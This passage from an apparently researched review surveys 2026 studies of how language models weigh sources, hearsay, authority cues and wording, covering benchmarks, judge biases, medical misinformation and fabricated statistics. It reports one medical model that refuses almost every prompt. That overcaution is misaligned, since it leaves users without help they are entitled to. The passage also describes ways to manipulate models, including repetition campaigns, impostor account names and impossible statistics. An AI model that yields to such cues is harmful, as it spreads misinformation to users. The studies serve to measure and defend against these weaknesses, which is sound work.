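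How a model should react is less clear. A model that ignored every source would lose useful evidence. A good reader changes an answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one, an ability called source discernment.

### A test with real news sites

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) introduces Learn2Discern, a test of this ability. A model first answers a numerical question. The researchers then tell it that a news site gave a particular number, ask "What do you think now?", and measure how much its answer changes.

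Their 4,248 questions range from ordinary trivia to obscure statistics, such as Angola's teacher-to-pupil ratio in 1984. They create each claim by multiplying the true answer by one third, one half, one, two or three. They then attribute the claim to one of 132 news sites, chosen to vary in popularity and reliability. The reliability ratings combine assessments by several organisations.

Suppose a model is asked how many countries Africa has. The correct answer is 54. If the model answers 50, is told that a site lists 27, and then answers 40, its answer has changed by 10. Source discernment is the rank correlation between the size of these changes and the reliability of the sites. A score of 1 would mean that more reliable sites always produced larger changes, and 0 would mean no relationship.

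Truth discernment is the rank correlation between the size of the change and how much the claim would improve the model's first answer:

improvement = |first answer − truth| − |claim − truth|

For the model that said 50, the improvement from a claim of 54 is 4 − 0 = 4, and the improvement from a claim of 27 is 4 − 27 = −23.

Ashkinaze and colleagues ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models. The size of the change had a correlation of 0.03 with a site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. The models barely responded to either, though they responded about twice as strongly to popularity. The table shows five of the models. The last column gives the share of cases in which a model kept a correct first answer after being shown a wrong claim.

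| | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Kept a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.026 | −0.043 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 0.22 | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.025 | −0.25 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.029 | 0.16 | 56% |

The correlations may understate the effect of the sources, because the size of a change also depends on the question. An answer about a national economy can change by billions, while an answer about how many legs an animal has can change only by a few. To avoid this problem, another measure compares two sites that make the same claim about the same question. The more reliable site produced the larger change 51% to 52% of the time, counting each tie as half, so the models also did barely better than chance on this measure.

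Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that larger and newer models improve on truth discernment but not on source discernment. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did each score slightly higher on source discernment than their "mini" versions, by less than 0.03. But GPT-5 did no better than GPT-5 mini and worse than GPT-4o, even though it had the highest truth discernment of all the models. The researchers suggest that a model can judge whether a number is plausible by reasoning, but needs specific knowledge about a news site to judge that site.

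Low truth discernment is partly excusable for the same reason. A model that has no idea how many pupils an Angolan teacher had in 1984 can't tell which claim would bring it closer to the truth. A model with good first answers would also tend to get a negative score if it treated every claim alike. If it always moved halfway towards the claim, it would go from 50 to 52 on hearing 54, and from 50 to 38.5 on hearing 27, so the worse claim would move it further.

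The source scores also have no obvious ideal value. A site that prints political falsehoods may still give the right number of African countries, so its overall rating is weak evidence about that claim. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) treats this as a core limitation of overall ratings, and its experiment gives fictional informants an accuracy record instead. Ashkinaze and colleagues chose general news sites to reduce the problem. They also surveyed 299 American chatbot users, who strongly agreed that a chatbot should change its answer more for a more reliable source (an average of 8.02 on a scale from 1 to 9). The ideal correlation is presumably above 0.03, even if it is well below 1.

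### Misjudging a source or not using the judgment

A model might score low because it can't distinguish reliable sites from unreliable ones, or because it can but doesn't adjust its answers accordingly. Ashkinaze and colleagues tried to separate these failures by prompting the model to rate the site from 0 to 1 before answering again, and to change its answer more for more reliable sites.

The models' ratings of the sites had a correlation of 0.41 with the real ratings, so they were partly accurate but wrong about many sites. The size of the models' changes had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, but only 0.089 with the real ones. The researchers conclude that the models both rate sources inaccurately and don't fully apply their own ratings.

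The correlation of 0.46 is hard to interpret. The prompt explicitly told the models to use their ratings, so they may use them less without that instruction. The models also gave each rating after seeing the claim. If a number looked absurd, a model might have rated the site lower and also changed its answer less, which would raise the correlation even if the model used no knowledge about the site.

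Still, asking for a rating roughly tripled source discernment, from about 0.03 to 0.089. Other prompts had different effects:

- Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved two measures related to truth.
- Asking the model to check first whether its original answer was correct helped it keep correct answers.
- Describing the task as Bayesian updating improved source discernment, but the models changed their answers too much and abandoned more correct ones.

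The basic prompt might also understate the models' source discernment. Someone who says "this site said the answer is 27" could be wrong about what the site said, so a careful model might discount all such reports equally. The researchers therefore ran 8,000 more trials on GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini. In half of them, the prompt stated that the model had searched the web and verified that the site gave this answer. In the other half, the prompt presented the claim as a search result. Neither version significantly changed source discernment, which stayed between 0.002 and 0.037. The test could have missed a small gain, but the low scores are probably not due to the claims being secondhand.

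### Weak discernment is not blanket trust

A model can score low on source discernment without believing every named source. A model that adopted every claim would score zero, but so would one that ignored every claim, because neither would distinguish between sites. The 13 models fell between these extremes. Overall, they kept a correct answer 72% of the time when a site contradicted it. Learn2Discern always presents claims with a source, so it can't measure how much naming one affects a model's answers.

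Shapira and colleagues show how much models can differ in their willingness to change an answer at all. For half of their questions, the model had first answered correctly and was then given a wrong suggestion; for the other half, it had answered incorrectly and was then given the right answer.

| | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a credible source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
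| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much more robust, but it also rejected many corrections that would have helped. A test that used only false suggestions would have rewarded its tendency to reject suggestions.

### Invented sources, side by side

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion from Learn2Discern. The researchers, a different team from the one that tested FEVER, gave 13 open models two tables about a fictional person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and each model had to choose between the two values. Because the subject was fictional, no model could know the answer.

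The researchers also invented the sources so that a model couldn't rely on a real newspaper's reputation. The sources were government agencies, newspapers, ordinary people and social media users such as "@GrantedMortal7505". The researchers presented every pair in both orders and measured how much adding sources to the tables changed the probability of each answer.

Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to ordinary people and social media users. Government ranked first overall and newspapers second. All the models also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Preferring government is often sensible here, since one of the invented agencies was a civil registry, where a person would look up a date of birth.

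All 13 models also preferred a table with a source to one without, whatever kind of source it was. This is the result closest to the Massey Hall error, because an invented name was enough to make a claim more convincing. But the table without a source was labelled "No source available", which could make a reader more suspicious than having no label at all.

An attribution can also make a claim less convincing, depending on what it is compared with. Jhang presented the same information in prompts either as something "learned" or as something that "someone said". With "someone said", the models' probabilities moved less, and they more often moved in the wrong direction. A claim with a vague source may therefore be more convincing than one explicitly described as having no source, but less convincing than one stated plainly as fact.

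The preference for institutions was easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against social media tables that contradicted it, in three arrangements:

| Support for the social media version | Average shift from the original preference | Preferred source |
|---|---|---|
| One user, same table shown twice | 30.04 points | Social media |
| Two users, one table each | 33.90 points | Social media |
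| Two users, both named on a single table | 6.17 points | Government |

A second copy of a claim from the same user adds no evidence, but it had a large effect on the models. Attributing the copy to a second user does add some evidence if the two users are independent, yet the extra name had only a small effect, so the models were mainly responding to repetition. The researchers compare this to the illusory truth effect, in which people find a statement more believable if they have seen it before. A campaign that posts the same falsehood many times could exploit this weakness.

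Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Training worked better, though Schuster and colleagues tested it on only one small model, Gemma 3 4B. They trained the model to give the same answer with and without repetition, then combined this with a prompt about credibility. When a repeated claim without a source competed with a government source, the combination cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% and preserved 72.5% of the original preference for government sources.

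The models also rarely declined to choose. In a separate test, the researchers offered the answer "Can't be answered", which is the sensible choice when two equally plausible tables disagree and neither has a source. Only one of the 13 models, Qwen2.5 32B, gave that answer an average probability above 50% in such cases.

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found similar preferences among real sources. They gave 12 models pairs of news stories or research papers with the same content but attributed to different outlets, and asked which had higher quality. The larger models had strong preferences that mostly agreed with one another. Some of these preferences depended sensibly on the topic. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health, but only 19% for papers on computer vision.

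A model can also favor the same source less when its name is written differently. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when given the full name, but only 53% when given the account name "@apfactcheck". This works against honest sources, and Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor could benefit from a name that looks right.

### When an expert is wrong

Some researchers identify the source by status rather than by name. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, took 5,000 multiple-choice questions in five languages and chose one wrong option for each. They then told four models that a subject expert, most people or someone else had chosen that option. Models switched from a correct answer to the wrong option in 41.1% of cases when told that an expert had chosen it, compared with 12.5% when told that most people had.

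They also described the source as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The table shows how often each model switched from a correct answer to the suggested wrong one.

| | Most people | Subject expert | Source right 20% of the time | Source right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.9% | 37.0% | 2.6% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.1% | 66.0% | 1.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.1% | 17.0% | 7.4% | 9.6% |
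| Qwen3 32B | 20.4% | 37.0% | 27.3% | 25.9% |

Following the expert was not always a mistake, given what the model knew. Suppose that a model assigns 70% to its own answer on a question with four options and 10% to each of the others. An expert who is right 90% of the time, and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, now chooses X, one of the unlikely options. The probability of X becomes

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.033 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.033) ≈ 0.75

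so the model should switch. If the expert is right only half the time, X reaches just 0.25 and the model should keep its answer. The prompt didn't say how good the expert was, and nothing in it revealed that the researchers had invented the expert.

The columns with stated accuracy are therefore easier to judge. Gemma and Claude gave far more weight to the better source, as they should. Qwen followed a usually wrong source about as often as a usually right one, and no assumption about experts can justify that. But even Gemma and Claude were trusting the prompt, since anybody can type "correct 90% of the time", and fabricated statistics raise the same problem.

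The lowest percentages may be partly noise. Ravikiran and Vohra added an irrelevant sentence to some prompts as a control, but they don't report how often that sentence made a model switch to the same wrong option. They also turned off extended reasoning where they could, so the models might do better with it on.

The effect also appears when the prompt contains the evidence needed to answer. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models short passages with yes-or-no questions and reported what nine experts, friends or other language models had answered. When the reported answer was wrong, the models gave it 36.5% of the time if it was attributed to experts and 16.0% if it was attributed to other models. Without any advice, they answered about 11% of the questions wrong, so the experts influenced them a lot and the other models only a little.

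In a second experiment, one expert and one language model gave opposite answers. The models being tested changed their answers on only about 7% of the passage questions, but 91.2% of those changes were towards the expert. When a friend replaced the expert, only 39.8% of changes were towards the friend.

A source's rank can influence a model's answer, as can the word "expert". *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 models on maths, law and medical questions, with answers endorsed by people at four levels of seniority. More senior endorsers generally had more influence, whether they were right or wrong. On one set of medical questions, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 54.3% without an endorsement. A board-certified physician's endorsement of the right answer raised the score by 38.1 percentage points. Endorsement of a wrong answer lowered it by 35.6 points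 when it came from the physician, but by only 1.9 when it came from a first-year medical student.

The first-year student's support for the right answer lowered accuracy by 12.7 points. This resembles the way people treat some sources' support for a claim as evidence against it, although there is little reason to treat a first-year student that way.

Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible as other models. Their method can't fully support this, because they read the probabilities of the answer options without letting the models write out any reasoning first.

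### Swapping the labels on evidence

Some fact-checking systems attach a reliability label to each piece of evidence they retrieve. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, tested what happens when the labels are wrong by swapping "HIGH" and "LOW" while leaving the evidence and website names unchanged. The model had to classify the evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it or insufficient, report its confidence, and choose whether to search for more.

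Confidence and requests to search nearly always moved in the sensible direction. But swapping the source also changed 4% to 23% of confident verdicts from Qwen3 models, depending on the model and dataset, and up to 50% of those from Veri-R1, a system trained to check facts.

Not all of these changes are errors. One claim was that the American immigration agency ICE had removed thousands of gang members, and the evidence was two figures from the agency's own website. When the researchers relabelled the website "LOW", a model switched from "supported" to "not enough information". Su and colleagues count this as a failure because the evidence text hadn't changed. But a person who learned that a website was unreliable could reasonably stop relying on its figures.

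A complete reversal is harder to defend. The model also checked a claim that mourners had not practised social distancing at the funeral of the civil rights leader John Lewis. When the label on a Facebook post with evidence against the claim changed from "LOW" to "HIGH", the model changed its verdict from "supported" to "refuted", with 95% confidence both times. The new verdict happened to be correct, but the text had not changed.

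In the main test, reversals made up 13% to 40% of the changed verdicts. For one group of claims, some verdicts reversed even though the swap lowered every "HIGH" label and raised none, and so gave the model no reason to believe the opposite.

Further training on fact-checking raised the share of confident cases in which the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model changed its verdict in the main test from 10.5% to 15.0%. But reversals fell from 4.2% to 2.6%, and the whole increase came from switches to or from "not enough information". Su and colleagues also trained models on each claim with both the original and the swapped labels. This reduced changed verdicts in four of six tests for a smaller model but had no detectable effect on the larger one.

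Other labels have little effect. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) reports that models rated the same answers about 0.10 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt attributed them to the model itself rather than to another assistant. The models still corrected every wrong answer in the comparison, whoever had supposedly written it.

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) found a case where labels swayed people more than they swayed models. They showed 505 people comments on news stories. Some comments contained a logical fallacy, and the researchers varied whether the label credited a human, an AI or both. On a five-point scale of logical accuracy, people gave the fallacious comments an average of 3.35 when the label credited a human and 2.53 when it credited an AI. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave similar ratings under every label.

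The labels may have been less persuasive than the experts in Bajaj and Tiganj's experiment because "written by a human" doesn't suggest expertise. Another possible explanation is that models rely on sources mainly when they lack other information, and a fallacy can be identified from the comment alone. But the experts swayed the models even though the passages in that experiment also contained the information they needed.

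### How both results can be right

Learn2Discern found almost no sensitivity to a source's reliability, while *Whose Facts Win?* found consistent preferences. The choice of models can't fully explain this difference, because both studies tested Qwen2.5 7B. Khan and colleagues also tested it and found it among the models with stronger preferences.

The type of answer may explain part of the difference. In Learn2Discern, a model can keep its own number, and it often gives the same answer whichever site is named. If a model always either kept its number or adopted the claim outright, a score of 52% in the comparison of two sites would mean that it adopted the more reliable site's claims only four percentage points more often. In *Whose Facts Win?*, the model has no answer of its own to keep and must choose between two equally plausible values, so even a slight preference can decide the outcome.

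A consistent preference can also be small. Before its extra training, Gemma 3 4B favoured government sources over social media by only 3.4 percentage points on average.

The sources differ too. "Government agency" and "subject expert" describe a source's standing, whereas the name of an obscure news site helps only a model that knows the site's record. All the sources in Learn2Discern are news sites, so they also differ less from one another than a civil registry does from an anonymous account. This fits the finding that the models' ratings of the sites were only moderately accurate.

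Showing a model two sources together may also prompt a comparison that it wouldn't make if shown only one. Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible. The stated preferences were usually stronger than those in the models' actual choices, and in 38 of 195 cases they were significantly reversed. A model's stated preferences are therefore an imperfect guide to how it uses sources.

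None of these studies tested both designs on the same questions. A researcher could do this by giving a model two Learn2Discern claims about the same question, first separately and then side by side. If the model preferred the more reliable site only when the claims appeared side by side, what it has learned about sources would help little when it reads a single report, as in the Massey Hall case.

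## What happens when only the wording changes?

A paired test can also keep the claim the same and change only its wording. This can show whether models respond to wording like the flat "NO" in the Massey Hall tweet.

### Nineteen ways to say that London is the capital of France

Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) introduced EoBench ("EoB" stands for "expression of belief") in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* to test how wording affects whether models give up something they know. They took 3,462 facts on subjects such as capitals and authors, replaced each correct answer with a wrong one, and expressed each false claim in 19 ways, making 65,778 items.

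The researchers ran 18 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, from Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families. Half were base models, which have learned only to continue text. The other half were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had trained them further to follow requests.

Each model received a claim, such as "The capital of France is London", followed by a yes-or-no question. In one prompt the question was whether Paris is the capital of France, and in another it was whether London is. A model counted as accepting the claim if it answered "no" for Paris and "yes" for London, and as rejecting it if it gave the opposite answers. A single question would have been misleading, because some models tend to answer "no" whatever the question is.

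Du and colleagues counted only facts that a model had answered correctly in both directions without the false claim. They also dropped two models that knew fewer than 10% of the facts, which left 16. Their measure, the context-following rate, is

accepted / (accepted + rejected)

If a model accepts 30 claims, rejects 50, and answers "yes" to both questions or "no" to both for another 20, its rate is 30/80, or 37.5%.

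For each model, they ranked the 19 wordings by this rate. They then tested whether each wording's average rank differed from what random shuffling would produce. Ten wordings did:

| Wording | Example | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Child-directed | "Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London" | High |
| Imperative | "Remember that London is the capital of France" | High |
| Formal | "The sovereign capital of the French Republic is London" | High |
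| Authority | "According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London" | High |
| Supposition | "Suppose London is the capital of France" | High |
| Emotional appeal | "Just accept the truth that London is the capital of France!" | High |
| Question | "Isn't London the capital of France?" | Low |
| Weak certainty | "The capital of France might be London" | Low |
| Belief report | "My brother believes the capital of France is London" | Low |
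| Counterfactual | "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France" | Low |

The ranks show which wordings tended to persuade more, but not by how much. A wording could rank first for a model by persuading it of one more claim in a hundred than the next-best wording did, or fifty more.

The low ranks mostly make sense. "My brother believes" and "might be" don't commit the speaker to the claim, and the counterfactual doesn't assert it at all, so a model shouldn't treat them like plain statements.

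Some of the high ranks may also reflect a reasonable interpretation of the prompt. Someone who hears "Suppose London is the capital of France" and is then asked whether London is the capital may say "yes" to play along. "Remember that" is an instruction, and a model trained to follow instructions might obey it without rating the claim as any more credible. The yes-or-no questions can't distinguish belief in the claim from cooperation with the user.

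Formal tone and appeals to authority are closer to the cues in the Massey Hall tweet, and both ranked high. But so did the tone people use with small children, which sounds nothing like an official statement. Sounding official may help a claim, but it can't be the only thing that makes wording persuasive.

The authority and belief-report wordings also differ in both the status of the source and the phrase used to attribute the claim. The authorities included the United Nations and the British Library, while the believers included a neighbour and a dentist. "According to" presents the claim as information from the source, whereas "believes" presents it only as an opinion. The British Library might have ranked lower if the sentence had said that it "believes" something.

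### Does "definitely" help?

EoBench gives no evidence that "definitely" persuades models more than a plain statement. Neither wording's average rank differed significantly from chance, although Du and colleagues did not test the two against each other. One possible reason is that a plain statement already sounds certain. Mahr and Csibra's participants treated a plain statement about a basketball score much like an eyewitness report. If models read plain statements similarly, most of the effect of confident wording would come from leaving out hedges, as in the Massey Hall tweet.

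In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) added 50 phrases expressing different degrees of certainty to trivia questions, just before the model had to answer. For example, a prompt might ask for the capital of France and continue with "I think it's", leaving the model to finish the sentence.

With GPT-3, phrases expressing certainty led to an average accuracy of 40%, compared with 47% for hedges. On one set of questions, accuracy was 42% with "I'm certain it's" and 56% with "I would need to double check but maybe it's." Factive verbs such as "realize" caused the largest losses. "We realize it's" led to only 14% accuracy on capital cities, while many other phrases led to perfect scores on the same questions.

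The differences were smaller in GPT-4, which scored 82.2% with hedges and 79.3% with phrases such as "I'm certain". Phrases that cited a source, such as "Wikipedia says it's", generally improved accuracy.

These results show that a phrase that contains no information about France can change a model's answer about the country's capital. They don't show that models are less likely to accept confident claims from people, because the phrase introduced the model's own answer, not someone else's claim.

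### Larger models give way less often

In EoBench, larger Gemma and Llama models tended to follow the false claims less than smaller ones. The smallest instruction-tuned Gemma accepted almost every claim, even though the analysis included only facts it had gotten right on its own. The instruction-tuned Qwen models followed the claims at a high rate regardless of model size, except when the wording varied the source of the information.

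Instruction-tuned models also generally followed false claims less than their base versions did. Qwen3 8B was an exception, and its instruction-tuned version agreed with the claims 18.1% more than its base version did.

A lower rate is better on this test only because every claim is false. Comparisons between models are also imperfect because each model was tested only on facts it already got right. A larger model may have been tested on more obscure facts than a smaller one.

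Unlike all of these models, the Massey Hall model had no stored answer about the show that could counter the tweet, so a low score on EoBench would not mean that it could handle breaking news.

### "You learned" and "someone said"

Models respond differently when a prompt marks information as hearsay. Jhang's October 2026 experiment tested this with short descriptions of photographs. A model read a description and gave the probability that another statement about the scene was true. In separate prompts, it also received a new sentence that made the statement more or less likely, introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

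An example from Jhang's introduction shows the idea. If the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. Suppose a model first puts the probability of rain at 70%. It then raises this to 90% on learning that the sky was dark, or lowers it to 40% on learning about the festival. Its average shift in the right direction is

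((90 − 70) + (70 − 40)) / 2 = 25 points

Jhang tested 13 models in 15 configurations, counting a model again if its settings or the way of running it changed. All 15 shifted in the right direction on average, by 16.1 to 28.9 points when the prompt said "you learned". In 13 of them, "someone said" significantly reduced the shift by 2.0 to 8.9 points, or 11% to 37% of the original shift.

The table shows six configurations. The last column gives the share of new sentences that moved the model's answer the wrong way, first with "you learned" and then with "someone said".

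| | Average shift with "you learned" | Reduction with "someone said" | Moved the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | 4.1 | 5.0% → 7.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 5.4 | 9.2% → 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 7.9% → 12.5% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 20.0 | 4.8 | 16.3% → 22.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, run locally | 18.6 | 2.0 | 14.6% → 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 | 16.3% → 19.2% |

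The reduction for gpt-oss-120b could have been due to chance. The other exception, Qwen3.5 4B, shifted very slightly more with "someone said". Jhang tested only one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, at two levels of reasoning effort, and it discounted hearsay by 4.1 points at both.

A model should shift its probability less in response to hearsay, because "learned" implies that the information is true and "said" does not. But nobody knows how much less, so a reduction of four points might be too small, too large or about right. The people who labelled the original sentences recorded only whether each made the statement more or less likely, and no human participants gave probabilities under the two wordings.

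Shifts in the wrong direction are harder to defend. One scene involved two college football players in a game. A Gemma 4 model lowered its probability for a statement about the scene from 80% to 0% when it "learned" that the players were all ten years old, but raised it to 100% when "someone said" they were. It would be sensible to dismiss the remark as absurd and stay at 80%, but raising the probability treats the remark as evidence for the opposite conclusion.

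Jhang concludes that hearsay wording changes the direction of some shifts as well as their size. Random variation might explain part of this. When Jhang asked Qwen3 8B the same question twice, its two answers differed by an average of 9.6 points. If hearsay makes the real shift smaller while this variation stays the same, more answers will end up on the wrong side of the starting point. The reversal in the football example is much too large for random variation to be a likely explanation, but many of the other reversals were ten points or less.

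EoBench's result is compatible with Jhang's, though it seems less favourable to the idea that models notice hearsay, because "I've heard that" did not rank significantly low. EoBench records only yes-or-no answers, and a model can become a few points less confident without changing its answer. The models in EoBench could also draw on a fact they knew, whereas Jhang's had to judge an unfamiliar scene.

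Neither experiment tests whether models discount hearsay from a named institution. A model that discounts an anonymous remark may not discount a claim introduced by "Security at Massey Hall tells CP24".

### When one model grades another

Researchers and companies often use a language model to grade other models' answers, and wording can affect these grades too. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested model graders on answers with added phrases that expressed certainty or doubt but did not change whether the answer was correct. Most model graders were biased against answers with these phrases, especially phrases that expressed doubt. Human graders based their judgments on whether the answer was correct.

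Penalising doubt can be reasonable when a grader doesn't know which answer is right. In the face-matching experiment by Pulford and colleagues, the partner with better evidence tended to be more confident, so doubt was to some extent a sign of weaker evidence. But a grader marking correctness should give "I think it was 1932" full marks if the year was 1932.

Graders were also biased against expressions of certainty. If they simply rewarded confidence, adding "I'm certain" should have raised an answer's score. The result fits better with a preference for flat statements that don't mention certainty at all.

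Graders can also give too much credit for references. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) calls this authority bias and warns that it could favour an answer with irrelevant or invented citations. For example, if an engineer asks how to configure a network, a grader might prefer a reply that cites a non-existent technical standard to a correct reply that cites nothing. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which graders were swayed by authority cues and attractive formatting, or preferred eloquent answers to more accurate ones.

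A label outside the answer can have a similar effect. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between two answers, each labelled with its supposed author. Both models favoured experts over people in general, people over language models, and language models over unknown authors. They also favoured answers labelled new over answers labelled old.

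The graders' explanations of their choices did not properly reflect these influences. The Massey Hall model cited CP24's credibility, but a source could influence another model just as much without that model mentioning it.

### False advice in hospital notes and on social media

Medical text offers a more practical test, because models increasingly summarise patients' records. In February 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a study of 20 models in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a summary from the hospital system where several of the researchers work, describes the three kinds of text they used:

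- real hospital discharge notes, each with one false recommendation added
- health myths from the social media site Reddit
- 300 short clinical scenarios that physicians had written and checked

One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk to soothe their symptoms. Several models treated this as ordinary medical guidance, although such bleeding can be an emergency.

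In the basic version of the test, each prompt asked a model whether the text contained anything medically incorrect. According to HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI*, the models accepted the false information in 31.7% of 158,000 such prompts. The rate was 46.1% for hospital notes and 8.9% for social media posts.

Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior researchers, concludes that for these models the way a claim is written matters more than whether it is correct. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) emphasises the apparent source instead. A discharge note differs from a Reddit post in both wording and apparent source, so comparing them can't separate the two explanations.

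The claims also differed. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that physicians chose 140 myths from more than 760 social media posts, while the hospital notes contained recommendations that physicians had made up for the study. One of these recommendations was for a patient to dissolve a laxative in hot water to activate its ingredients. Science-Based Medicine, however, describes the test as presenting the same false claims in clinical and casual language.

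The myths may have been easier to reject because the models' training data included corrections of them. An invented instruction about a laxative would have no such corrections, and it also sounds more plausible than the claims about rectal garlic in some of the posts. The difference between 46.1% and 8.9% could therefore be due to training data and plausibility as well as wording.

The clinical scenarios give another reason to doubt that professional medical language is enough to make a model accept a false claim. Physicians wrote these too, yet the models rarely accepted the false information in them.

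Another part of the study comes closer to changing only the wording. The researchers repeated each case with ten kinds of faulty argument added to the prompt. An endorsement from a senior clinician raised acceptance from 32% to 35%, and a warning that ignoring the advice could have serious consequences raised it to 34%. Saying that many people supported the claim reduced acceptance to 11.9%.

The clinician's endorsement had a smaller effect than the headline comparison might suggest, and the test did not isolate that effect. In the examples Science-Based Medicine gives, the basic prompt asks the model to look for incorrect information, while the prompt with the endorsement asks whether the statement is medically correct. A model that tends to agree with whatever a question suggests would accept more claims with the second prompt even without the endorsement.

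The drop after an appeal to popularity is too large to dismiss easily. It suggests that models don't treat every kind of social support as a reason to believe a claim. But the models may only have recognised a stock example of a bad argument, which would not help them with a false claim that comes without such an argument.

As in EoBench, larger models generally did better. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of the false information on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o accepted 10.6%, according to Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements*. Specialised medical training did not always improve results, and some medical models did much worse than GPT-4o. The medical model MediPhi accepted none of the false information, but only because it refused to answer almost every prompt.

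## Why do models do it?

Researchers have offered four main explanations for why models trust credible-looking text. Each makes a different prediction.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model lacks the knowledge to check | It accepts only flaws that it can't identify even when asked |
| It can check but doesn't | It accepts flaws that it identifies when asked |
| It learned a shortcut from its training text | It trusts cues that usually accompany true statements, even before anyone rates its answers |
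| It learned from human ratings | It trusts the cues more after training on ratings |

More than one of these explanations can be true. A model might learn a shortcut from text, keep it because raters like the result, and use it mostly when it can't check a claim. Liu and colleagues blame the Massey Hall error on weak pragmatic reasoning. That would explain why the model missed that a denial implies a rumour, but not why it treated a named source as proof that the claim had been checked.

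### An impossible number in a message thread

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tests the first two explanations most directly. Its prompts imitate a workplace chat in which four sources disagree about a number and somebody asks the AI assistant for its best estimate. In one scenario, an investment firm wants to know what share of customers a company called Aurex keeps. A partner at the firm has a gut feeling, a bank has published a figure, an executive at a customer passes on another, and the firm's own analyst has run a model. The other two scenarios concern the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease.

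Only the analyst's message changes in style. In the investment scenario, it takes six forms:

- a bare figure, such as 49%
- the figure with a plausible method, based on 18 months of data from 2,400 accounts
- the same method with a valid 95% confidence interval (the likely margin of error) of 46% to 52%
- the same method with an impossible interval of 48.97% to 49.03% and a tiny p-value
- technical jargon that doesn't suit the task, with or without a statistic attached

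Simple arithmetic exposes the impossible interval. For a share of 49% among 2,400 accounts, the margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 2,400) ≈ 0.02

or two percentage points either way. A margin of 0.03 points would require more than ten million accounts.

Pradhan and Goley also varied which sources agreed, whether the partner mentioned an investment committee meeting, and whether sources disclosed a conflict of interest. That made 2,304 combinations per scenario, and they ran each one 20 times on each model. The six main models were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, and the open models Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think.

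To measure how far a model followed the analyst, they used the Source Preference Index:

index = (estimate − consensus) / (analyst's value − consensus)

The consensus is the average of the other sources. The index is 0 if the model ignores the analyst and 1 if it adopts the analyst's figure. In one trial, the analyst said 49% and the others said 85%, 82% and 80%, which average 82.3%. Sonnet 4.5 settled on a range of 52% to 55%. Taking 55%, the index is

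(55 − 82.3) / (49 − 82.3) ≈ 0.82

and taking 52%, it is 0.91. Sonnet had noticed the impossible interval in this trial. It called the interval "suspicious" and wrote "Something seems off", then gave the analyst's figure "significant weight" anyway.

### What persuaded the models

When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, Opus 4.5's index averaged 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. Across all models and scenarios, adding impossible statistics to a description of the method raised the index about 74% as much as adding valid ones. For example, if valid statistics raised the index from 0.40 to 0.50, impossible ones would raise it to about 0.47.

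A precise number could also pull an estimate towards it without making its source seem credible. So Pradhan and Goley ran a version in which models gave no estimate and only named the source they would rely on most. Pooled across scenarios, the six models chose the analyst who gave impossible statistics 76% to 100% of the time, compared with 7% to 36% for the analyst who gave only a figure.

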